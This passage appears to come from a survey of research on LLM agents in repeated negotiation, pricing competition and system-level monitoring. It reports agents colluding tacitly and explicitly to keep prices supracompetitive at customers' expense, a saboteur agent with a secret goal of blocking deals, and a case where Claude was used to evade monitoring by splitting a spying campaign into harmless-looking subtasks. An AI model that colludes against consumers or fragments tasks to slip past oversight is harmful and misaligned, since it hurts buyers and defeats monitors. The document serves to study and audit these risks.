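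This was a price negotiation, so when one side fails to improve, the other gets more and the total doesn't change. In another of their games, both agents can gain. One starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y, and each values the resource it has less of five times as highly as the one it has more of. If they swap all the units they value less, each triples the value of its holdings, from 25 to 75.

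Liu, Wang and colleagues improved agents' results in both games with a method based on *fictitious play*, a learning rule in which a player chooses the best response to the other's average past behaviour. Before each move, the agent drafts five candidate offers. A second model, given the earlier negotiations, imitates the opponent so the agent can simulate each offer's outcome. In the exchange game, the combined value was highest when both agents used this method. Longer reasoning alone was less reliable and sometimes made results worse. When Liu, Gu and colleagues tried the same method on single deals, it raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score only from 24.5 to 25.9 out of 100, perhaps because there were no earlier deals to learn from.

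*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated negotiation over a much longer period. Eighteen models each ran online stores for five simulated years, buying stock from suppliers whose pricing followed fixed rules. Some suppliers were fraudulent, but the test of learning covered only honest ones. An honest supplier never sells below a fixed minimum price, so the lowest price an agent has already paid is a useful starting point for the next negotiation.

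In 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down. Fan and colleagues measured how much each agent overpaid relative to the best price it had previously obtained, then compared that with the overpayment expected if the same prices had come in random order. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best bargainer in single deals, yet its overpayment was 1.42 times the random-order figure. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview showed the clearest sign of pushing prices down, with a ratio of 0.83. Alibaba developed that model, and many of the benchmark's creators also work there.

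One possible reason for the lasting overpayment is that the program didn't show agents their closed deals again. The program deleted the oldest parts of the conversation as it grew, so agents had to save important prices in a notebook of up to 20 entries. A missing record may therefore have kept the pattern going here, whereas in the earlier experiments on memory, old actions in the record did. The overpayment is inefficient for the store's owner, but it is extra profit for the supplier, so it doesn't by itself reduce the total surplus.

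### The same group in a series of negotiations

Repeated dealings also let agents learn whom to trust, which may matter because honesty doesn't necessarily help an agent in a single deal. In 3,270 one-off negotiations, *PieArena* (2026) found that the side with the better reputation tended to get slightly less of the surplus, as did the side that lied less. For a typical gap between the two sides in either reputation or lying, the difference in share was just under 2 percentage points.

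*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tests whether trust formed in earlier negotiations helps a group reach later agreements. Five agents represent a company, a transport department, a privacy group, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project has five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible packages. The agents take turns proposing a package, which passes if at least four of the five accept it. If nothing passes within 15 rounds, each party gets its no-deal payoff.

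One agent, the saboteur, has the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The other four can always reach a deal without it, because every project has at least seven packages that give all four more than their no-deal payoffs. But if the saboteur votes no, one more rejection blocks the deal.

The agents kept their identities from one project to the next, but their preferences changed and they didn't see the earlier conversations. Only a private trust score for each of the others carried over. After each negotiation, the agents updated these scores in one of three ways:

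- **Counting:** the agent counted reliable and unreliable actions, and a formula turned the counts into a score.
- **Rubric:** the agent scored the others on five measures, such as how often their vote blocked a deal.
- **Free judgment:** the agent chose its own criteria.

By the fifth negotiation, agents in the main setting gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. The table shows how often the groups reached agreement, with ranges across the three scoring methods. Each condition covers ten groups and 200 negotiations.

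| | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |

Trust scores alone did not significantly increase agreement rates. Adding guidance on how to use the scores in proposals and votes raised Grok's agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points compared with having no scores. Gemini's agreement rate rose by a large amount only when there was one hard bargainer, even though Gemini's trust scores were sometimes more accurate than Grok's.

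Guidance needed informative scores to work. When Sarker and colleagues fixed every score at 0.5, guidance lowered agreement in three of the four groups in the table, and with random scores it had no significant effect. In another test, they gave Grok agents the scores that other Grok agents had formed without guidance. With one hard bargainer, adding guidance to these scores raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points compared with the scores alone. The unguided agents had therefore carried useful information from one negotiation to the next but had not used it well.

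In many failed negotiations, an honest agent proposed a package good enough for all four honest parties, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. This happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and two hard bargainers, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

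Suppose a party gets 62 points without a deal, is offered 77 and hopes for 92. Rejecting the offer makes sense only if the chance of getting 92 later exceeds $(77-62)/(92-62)$, or one half. Without trust scores, fewer than half of these negotiations ended in any agreement, so holding out probably lowered a party's expected score in most cases.

The pattern arose partly because the prompts for hard bargainers included, in every negotiation, instructions to reject offers that barely beat their no-deal payoff and to ignore the running clock. The groups also couldn't look back at earlier failures to see which votes had mattered. The agreement rates are averages over 20 negotiations, so they don't show whether groups improved with experience.

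A high agreement rate does not mean the deals are good. GPT-5.4 Mini agents with reasoning switched off agreed in 99.5% of negotiations, but in about two thirds of them at least one agent accepted less than it would have received with no deal. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed about 95% of the time even without trust scores, so not all models have trouble reaching agreement.

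Other kinds of carry-over can help more directly. In *EvolveMAS* (2026), the same six parties negotiated 50 times, and agents could reuse patterns they had learned from earlier negotiations. The share of sessions with a proposal that all six accepted rose from 24% to 46% when agents managed their own memories, and from 74% to 86% when a separate agent managed them. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 sessions, but the results suggest that who manages the memories matters at least as much as whether anything carries over.

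### Delegating purchases and sales

Companies already use agents in some negotiations. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for large buyers, including Boeing and BP. Alibaba's Accio helps sourcing agents negotiate prices with suppliers, and FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu. In Anthropic's Project Deal demonstration, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of employees without a human approving each step, and the more capable agents got better prices.

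These examples show that firms delegate negotiations, but they don't show how often both sides use agents or how good the resulting deals are. Commercial systems often have safeguards that the experiments leave out, such as cost checks, approval rules and human sign-off.

Weaker models need a check on each contract's profit. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the oldest and weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagship models. A profit check would not catch an even split of terms that the two sides should have traded, or a price above what the same supplier accepted last month. To find missed trades, a firm has to tell its agent how much each term is worth to it and have the agent explore packages of terms. The agent also needs a reliable record of past prices, and an instruction to start from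 the best one, to avoid overpaying.

The choice of model also affects how the buyer and seller split the surplus. When each model negotiated with itself, the buyer received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

Firms may also make their agents too tough. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) found that a rigid, tough strategy exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models, so a firm that expects an accommodating counterpart has a reason to tell its agent to hold out. If both firms do this, they may lose deals that would have benefited them both, as the hard bargainers in the trust experiment did. Each firm might still be reluctant to soften its instructions first, because a softer agent would get worse terms from a partner that stayed tough.

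## Pricing and competition between sellers

Customers have no say in posted prices, unlike negotiated ones, so cooperation between sellers can come at the customers' expense. *Tacit collusion* means keeping prices *supracompetitive*, or above the Nash equilibrium of the one-round pricing game, without an agreement or direct communication. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has traditionally looked for explicit deals, which sellers don't need if their software learns to keep prices high on its own.

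### A standard market with two sellers

In *Bertrand competition*, sellers set prices at the same time, and customers then choose what to buy. Most studies of pricing agents use a version in which the products differ somewhat, so a cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them. With *logit demand*, seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{1+\sum_j e^{(a-p_j)/\mu}}$$

units at price $p_i$ and earns a profit of $(p_i-c)\,q_i$. Here $a$ is the quality of the products, $c$ is the cost of a unit, and $\mu$ measures how much the products differ. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used this market to study pricing algorithms in 2020, with two sellers, $a=2$, $c=1$ and $\mu=0.25$, and most later work keeps their numbers.

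They also measured collusion with a profit index,

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the Nash price, and $\pi^M$ is the profit if a monopolist set both prices. The table shows what happens when both sellers charge the same price. Customers' surplus is the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

| Common price | Profit per seller | Profit index | Customers' surplus |
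|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.71 | 0.508 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 0.327 |
| 2.40 | 0.201 | −0.19 | 0.085 |

A price of 1.70 is halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, but it gives the sellers 71% of the extra profit because profit changes little near its peak. Above the monopoly price, so many customers leave that the index falls again. A low index can therefore mean either that sellers are competing or that they charge far more than the monopoly price. Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises the two sellers' combined profit by 0.229 and costs their customers 0.388.

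Each seller is still tempted to undercut. If the rival charges the monopoly price, the most profitable reply is about 1.66, which earns 0.41 in that round and leaves the rival with 0.20. Suppose the rival then charges the Nash price forever, as in the grim-trigger strategy. Undercutting doesn't pay if

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229} \approx 0.39.$$

Sellers that change prices every day or week lose almost nothing by waiting a round, so they easily meet this condition. But charging the Nash price forever is also an equilibrium, so the calculation doesn't determine which price they will reach.

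The sellers in the 2020 study used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each price by trial and error. They reached high prices without communicating, and learned to punish a price cut for a while before returning to the high price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether such results reflect coordination or too little exploration of other prices. Q-learning also needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, so it was never an obvious choice for real firms.

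### How a few words in the prompt change the price

Language models avoid both problems because they are already trained and can adapt to many situations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) therefore put GPT-4 agents in the same market. Each run lasts 300 rounds. An agent sees its costs, an upper limit on sensible prices, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it wrote for itself. It doesn't see the demand formula and isn't told that its rival is a language model.

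A model that is bad at pricing could charge too much by mistake. To rule this out, Fish and colleagues first had five models set prices for a monopolist. GPT-4 came close to the most profitable price within 100 rounds in all three of its runs, but none of the other four models ever settled on it.

They then compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The *profit prompt* also told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The *undercutting prompt* encouraged risky or aggressive exploration and mentioned that charging less than the competitor typically increases sales.

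Both the undercutting prompt and the profit prompt led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with the profit prompt also correctly answered that undercutting sells more, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

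Prices stayed high when demand fluctuated slightly, when one product was better than the other, and when the two sellers had different prompts. In these mixed pairs, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. A firm might therefore prefer the undercutting prompt, even though two firms earn more in total if both use the profit prompt.

In another 12 runs, Fish and colleagues told agents with the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price was 1.685, almost unchanged. This is consistent with the theory, because the prompt gave no discount factor and any value above 0.39 can support even the monopoly price.

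### Fear of price wars

Agents with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such text affects prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of all 42 runs, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its other notes, and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 tests, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038, so deleting the notes can't explain both results. For comparison, the monopoly price is 0.925 above cost.

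The effect is small in a single round, but a plan that an agent keeps for many rounds could move prices further. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so fear of price wars is probably only one of several causes.

The agents also responded to each other's prices. With the profit prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 predicted a cut of about 0.010 in the next round, and about half of any change in an agent's own price carried over from one round to the next. With the undercutting prompt, the response to a rival's cut was only about 0.002.

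Fish and colleagues interpret these responses as a system of rewards and punishments, but punishments this mild wouldn't deter a seller that could predict them. If a seller permanently lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.70 and its rival responded at the rates found with the profit prompt, the rival's price would end up only about 0.045 lower, and the seller would earn 0.39 per round instead of 0.34. A sudden large cut might provoke a harsher response than these averages suggest. Still, the agents may have kept prices high more out of caution than because their rivals would really have punished them.

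The main result holds to different degrees in newer models. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the profit prompt charged 1.79 on average and reached a profit index of about 0.43. The index would have been 0.89 if both sellers had always charged 1.79, so prices must have varied considerably between sellers, rounds or runs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash price.

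### Why most simple algorithms compete and some language models don't

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash and found prices close to the monopoly level. They also tested a market with much stronger competition, where the products are identical, the cheaper seller gets every customer, and sellers with equal prices split the market. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, customers pay at most 0.36, and most of the pricing programs choose from 21 evenly spaced prices in that range.

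When both sellers charge the top price, each earns a margin of 20 steps on half the market. A seller that undercuts by one step earns 19 steps on the whole market, almost twice as much. Undercutting is also more profitable at every other price more than two steps above cost, so the one-round equilibrium prices are 0.10, 0.113 and 0.126.

Most standard learning algorithms end up at these prices. They shift towards prices that have earned more, and the most profitable price is usually just below the rival's. When one seller cuts its price, the other's most profitable price falls too. The algorithms don't account for how a cut will affect the rival's future prices, so they keep undercutting each other. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that sellers whose swap regret vanishes can each keep a margin of at most one price step, though low external regret alone doesn't guarantee this.

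One study paired seven algorithms in all 28 possible ways for ten million rounds, and 25 pairings ended at competitive prices. The main exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried. Two copies of UCB stayed near the top price. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds to become competitive. Even with one price change per minute, that would take more than a year, during which such sellers could overcharge customers.

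With language models, the result depended on the deployment design. In the *full-history design*, which closely follows Fish and colleagues' setup, the agent sets one price per round after reading the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices. In the *summary design*, the agent reads a table of how much it sold and earned at each price it tried. It then assigns a probability to each price, and a program uses these probabilities to draw the prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds.

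Two full-history agents kept prices high even in the market with identical products, where customers got only 15% of the total surplus. Two summary agents brought prices down to the competitive range, and customers got 95%. The 50-round version of the summary design also used the profit prompt, so the prompt doesn't lead to high prices under every design.

Bichler and colleagues closely imitated the 25-round summary agent with a simple rule. The rule keeps much of its previous probabilities, gives more weight to prices that were recently profitable, and tends to avoid prices above the ones it has been using. This last tendency produces the downward drift.

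The logit market experiment was repeated with one feature changed at a time, five runs per change, to test which parts of the design mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved how far prices were above the Nash price. Under the full summary design, prices were above the Nash price by 13% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Single runs varied widely, so these figures are rough.

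Summaries also moved the drivers in Braess's paradox towards the one-round equilibrium. That shift hurt the drivers, but among sellers it helps customers.

A firm can have good reason to choose the summary design. Against four standard algorithms, the 25-round version earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds by undercutting them while they were still exploring. Full-history agents did worse against algorithms that made full use of the rival's prices. One such algorithm priced one or two steps below the agent and earned 71% of the combined profit over 300 rounds.

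High prices can arise even when only one seller is a language model. In one run, a full-history agent competed with a seller that followed a simple rule, raising its price by one step after a sale and lowering it by one step otherwise. From round 3, the agent matched the other seller's price. Equal prices split the market, so the rule-based seller made a sale every round and kept raising its price. Both sellers reached the top price in round 21 and stayed there.

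### Anchor-and-harvest

Because competitors may well use different designs, Bichler and colleagues paired a full-history agent with a version of the summary agent that chose new probabilities every round. They call the result *anchor-and-harvest*, in which one seller holds or keeps restoring a high price and another takes customers by charging less.

When both agents could see each other's prices, they moved to the top of the range after about 45 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, the full-history agent always charged 0.36. The summary agent matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, earning 66% of the profit. In the rounds when both charged 0.36, the full-history agent could have nearly doubled its profit by charging slightly less, so this stable pattern wasn't necessarily an equilibrium.

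When the summary agent couldn't see the rival's price, it still learned from its own sales that customers were paying high prices. It raised its price but usually kept it below the full-history agent's. From time to time, the full-history agent cut its price to win customers back, then returned to a high price. This cycle lowered the average price customers paid to 0.26, still about twice the highest competitive price. The summary agent took 71% of the profit.

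These results come from single runs, and runs with more sellers varied greatly. Three full-history agents repeatedly undercut each other and then raised prices again, while four settled at the top price from round 74. Three-seller markets that mixed the two designs ended at or near competitive prices. GPT-5.6 Terra agents also kept prices high, so the pattern isn't specific to Gemini.

### Sellers with different models

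Sellers may also buy their pricing tools from different companies. Lee studied this with four sellers in the logit market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The agents used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all small models set to their lowest level of reasoning. Lee tested each combination in the table in 20 runs of 200 rounds and measured the last 50 rounds of each run. The customer index is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the Nash price. A run counts as settled if at most five of those 50 rounds included a price change by any seller.

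| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Customer index | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
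| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

The GPT markets had a negative profit index because prices in most runs drifted far above the monopoly price, not because the sellers competed. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini agent starts, and each seller earned less than half the Nash profit. A seller that cut its price to about 1.80 would have earned roughly 16 times as much in that round, and would have been better off even if the others had then charged the Nash price forever. The agents nonetheless described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

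Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference was not significant. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose study of quantity competition Lee reviews, also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

The effect of mixing models in a market seems to depend on which models are present. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, and both adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then rarely changed them. Gemini's higher opening price may explain why markets with Gemini and either Claude or DeepSeek had higher profits than the average of the corresponding single-model markets. GPT agents kept changing their prices, which prevented most of their markets from settling. Most of these differences are not significant after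 correction for multiple tests, so they remain tentative.

When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini sellers kept prices high but DeepSeek sellers profited more. DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less on average, 1.79 compared with 1.85, which gave them a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. After round 30, Gemini sellers cut their own prices in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude sellers in response to 18%. High prices in these markets therefore seem to last more because sellers leave a settled price alone than because they punish undercutting.

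### When sellers can talk

Anthropic tested whether agents need to communicate to collude. Three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs set prices in a Bertrand market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately, and one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

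The agents had no direct way to communicate, but they matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too. But matching alone doesn't prove that prices were high, because identical sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price.

Fish and colleagues mention another experiment, by the company Andon Labs, in which models colluded through the communication channels available to them. Experiments that block communication may therefore underestimate how far real agents would raise prices.

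### The same restraint can harm buyers or help users

In *Cournot competition*, sellers choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two Gemini Pro agents choose quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, with payoffs of $x_i(15-x_1-x_2)$. These payoffs fit two sellers whose margin per unit is 15 minus their total output. In the one-round equilibrium, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If both produce 3.75 units, each earns 28.1.

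The agents started at 5 units. One then cut back to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent produce more, the other retaliated, then resumed cooperating once its rival cut back. Near the end of the game, the agents returned to selfish play.

Yao and colleagues call the cooperative result the social optimum, but they count only the agents' payoffs. If the agents are sellers, lower output raises their combined payoff by 6.25 and reduces buyers' surplus by 21.9, from 50 to 28.1.

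In the study's other game, users bid for shares of a network's limited capacity. Each user pays its bid and receives a share proportional to that bid. Suppose there are two users and the whole capacity is worth 2 to each. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and has a net gain of 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half but has a net gain of 0.9.

Here, holding back in bidding helps the network's users without changing who gets what. The operator loses 0.8 in revenue, which matters if it needs the money to run the network but much less if the bids are only a way to divide the capacity.

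In the network game, the prompt greatly helped agents cooperate. It told them that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised them to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would find this strategy on their own. When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they moved to the one-round equilibrium. Larger groups also learned to cooperate, except when agents could see only the total of everyone's actions.

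When bidders in an auction keep their bids low, the seller earns less. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount to both. In the one-round equilibrium, each bids the full value and gains nothing. The agents gained an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

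Sellers can also restrain competition by dividing up products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers with two products did this without communicating. According to Lee, each seller withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply. Specialising this way can lower production costs, but it leaves buyers of each product with less choice.

### How far these results apply to real markets

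One objection is that all of these markets are artificial. Real sellers manage stock, offer many products, change their prices at different times, and attract customers who differ from each other and may not compare every price.

In most of these experiments, agents see a complete record of their rivals' prices and the products never change, which makes a high price easy to notice and follow. Fish and colleagues' test with fluctuating demand only partly addresses this limitation, because the fluctuations were small and the agents still saw every price. The profit indices are therefore not forecasts for real markets. The more robust finding is that small changes to a prompt or to an agent's information can move prices considerably, since it held for several models and in more than one kind of market.

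Fish and colleagues report that Alibaba's Xianyu and several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. Bichler and colleagues note that in September 2026 Anthropic released a blueprint for commerce agents that can prepare price changes for a person to approve. A reviewer might catch an obvious mistake but would have little reason to reject a high price that raises the firm's profit.

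Evidence about effects on real prices comes mainly from pricing software other than language-model agents. According to research that Fish and colleagues cite, the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. These firms may also differ from others in other ways, so the software may not have caused the faster growth.

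Lee reviews field studies that offer more direct evidence. Sellers on Amazon changed their prices in patterns consistent with tacit collusion. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. We would expect this difference if high prices depend on how the two sellers' programs respond to each other.

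## What monitoring has to measure

Agents can drain a reserve or keep prices high through actions that each look reasonable. In the energy experiment, the GPT groups emptied the reserve even though their early requests were only slightly above what it could replace. A reviewer who checked requests one at a time would have found little to object to, because the problem shows up only in the total.

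In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) make the general point that good behaviour by each component doesn't guarantee a good effect from the whole, so effects have to be judged at the system level and against the system's purpose. People can also exploit this deliberately. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how a hacking group defeated Anthropic's monitoring by having Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and hand them to other Claude agents. Anderson also found very few multi-agent tests in the reports that developers publish with new models.

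### Welfare against a computed benchmark

The most direct measure compares what everyone gained with what they could have gained. It requires the payoffs of every affected group, including customers, and a model of the situation accurate enough to compute the best or competitive outcome. Monitors can then calculate the welfare efficiency or profit index used in earlier sections.

Errors in the benchmark carry over into the result. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran nine models in the standard pricing market for 300 rounds. Their appendix gives profits of 0.183 at the Nash price and 0.316 at the monopoly price for two sellers, but their reported prices imply 0.223 and 0.337. If they used the lower figures for their index, two sellers at the Nash price would score 0.30 instead of 0, and a reported index of 0.37 would be about 0.08 after correction. The benchmark in the energy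 experiment was also sensitive to the assumed discount factor.

Even a correct index doesn't show how the agents reached their prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) suggests a simple check. Multiplying every price and cost by ten leaves the incentives unchanged, so agents in equilibrium should keep the same position on the scale from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, moved from 1.86 to 0.98 on that scale. It was apparently anchoring on the size of the numbers, so its high prices were not evidence of a strategy.

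### Persistence across rounds

Measuring persistence requires each agent's sequence of actions, because a group average can stay constant while individual agents change what they do. For example, if half the agents play A, half play B and all of them switch every round, the share playing A stays at 50%.

One measure is the switching rate that Lorè and colleagues used. An agent that plays A with a fixed probability $p$, independently in each round, has an expected switching rate of $2p(1-p)$, which is 32% at $p = 0.8$ and cannot exceed 50%. A rate above 50%, such as Qwen's without messages, therefore means the agent is alternating systematically.

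A pair that alternates forever changes actions 100% of the time, so it appears maximally unstable even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. Comparing each action with the one two rounds earlier would catch this case. The rate of change also doesn't distinguish steady cooperation from steady defection. A long run of identical actions doesn't show which disturbances the pattern would withstand. Testing that requires disturbing the agents, for example by removing rewards and memories, as in Cahyono's experiment.

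### Regret

To calculate regret, an auditor needs the agent's actions and payoffs, and an estimate of what the agent would have earned from other actions if everyone else had behaved the same way. The table shows one-round regret for games from earlier sections. The last column compares each player's payoff with what they would get in the best outcome that treats both players equally.

| What both players do | Each earns | Best other action earns | Regret | Loss against best equal outcome |
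|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the monopoly price | 0.337 | 0.412 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Charge the Nash price | 0.223 | less than 0.223 | 0 | 0.115 |
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hunt stag | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A regret audit would flag the sellers at the monopoly price, but it would also flag two agents that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and pass the pairs stuck in mutual defection or hunting hare. So regret is a sensible measure where cooperation between the agents hurts others, as in a market. For a team of agents that ought to cooperate, a regret audit would penalise the good outcome and miss the outcomes that are worst for the agents.

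High regret doesn't prove collusion either. The Gemini sellers that stayed at a price of 3.00 had very high regret but earned less than half the Nash profit.

### An audit based on regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes requiring pricing algorithms to have low regret. A seller whose regret per round is close to zero is responding almost optimally to the market it faces, which the paper counts as competing. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do.

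They use swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, because having no external regret is too easy a test to pass. In their example, buyers' valuations of two products are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the second seller charges 0.66. The first seller can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Charging every buyer the same price would not have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret.

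In every round, the seller has to record the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew, and how much it sold. These records don't show how much it would have sold at other prices, so the audit estimates this by dividing the sales at each drawn price by the probability of drawing it. Suppose a seller charges some price with probability 0.1 and would sell 0.5 units at it. The audit counts $0.5/0.1 = 5$ units in rounds where the seller draws that price and zero in all others, so the average over many rounds approaches the correct 0.5.

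The regulator doesn't know the seller's cost, so it uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the lowest regret. It adds a margin for sampling error to that regret, and the seller passes if the total is at most twice a chosen threshold $r$.

For this to work, the seller must give every price some minimum probability $\underline{\pi}$. With $k$ possible prices, a highest price of $\bar p$ and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, it is enough to have

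$$T = 2\log\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

rounds of data. With ten prices up to 1, a threshold of 0.05, an error rate of 5% and a minimum probability of 1%, that is about 6.8 billion rounds. This is a guarantee that holds even in the least favourable market, so less data may do in practice. Still, the audit suits online sellers with huge numbers of transactions much better than a firm that changes its prices once a day.

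Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that sellers try every price. For an untried price, they assume the highest sales the data allow. Since sales don't rise with the price, these are the sales at the nearest lower price the seller used, or sales to every buyer if it used no lower price. They call regret calculated this way *pessimistic regret*. The burden is on the seller to record enough data to show that its regret is low.

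Many language-model agents settle on a price and leave it there. A seller that never varied its price would fail the refined audit even if the price were competitive, because under the audit's assumptions it could have charged more without losing a sale. To pass, the operator would have to vary the price deliberately. The summary design of Bichler and colleagues is closer to what the audit requires, because it already produces a probability for each price.

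The refinement also strengthens the case against external regret. Hartline and colleagues prove that one seller can lead a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices for a constant fraction of the rounds. Both sellers then earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has external regret in the long run. Two sellers can't reach this outcome if both keep their swap regret low.

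The unknown cost remains a weakness, because estimated regret depends on it. In a simulation with two Q-learning sellers, prices mostly settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator accepted 0.3 as plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and requiring third-party pricing software to log the cost that each seller enters.

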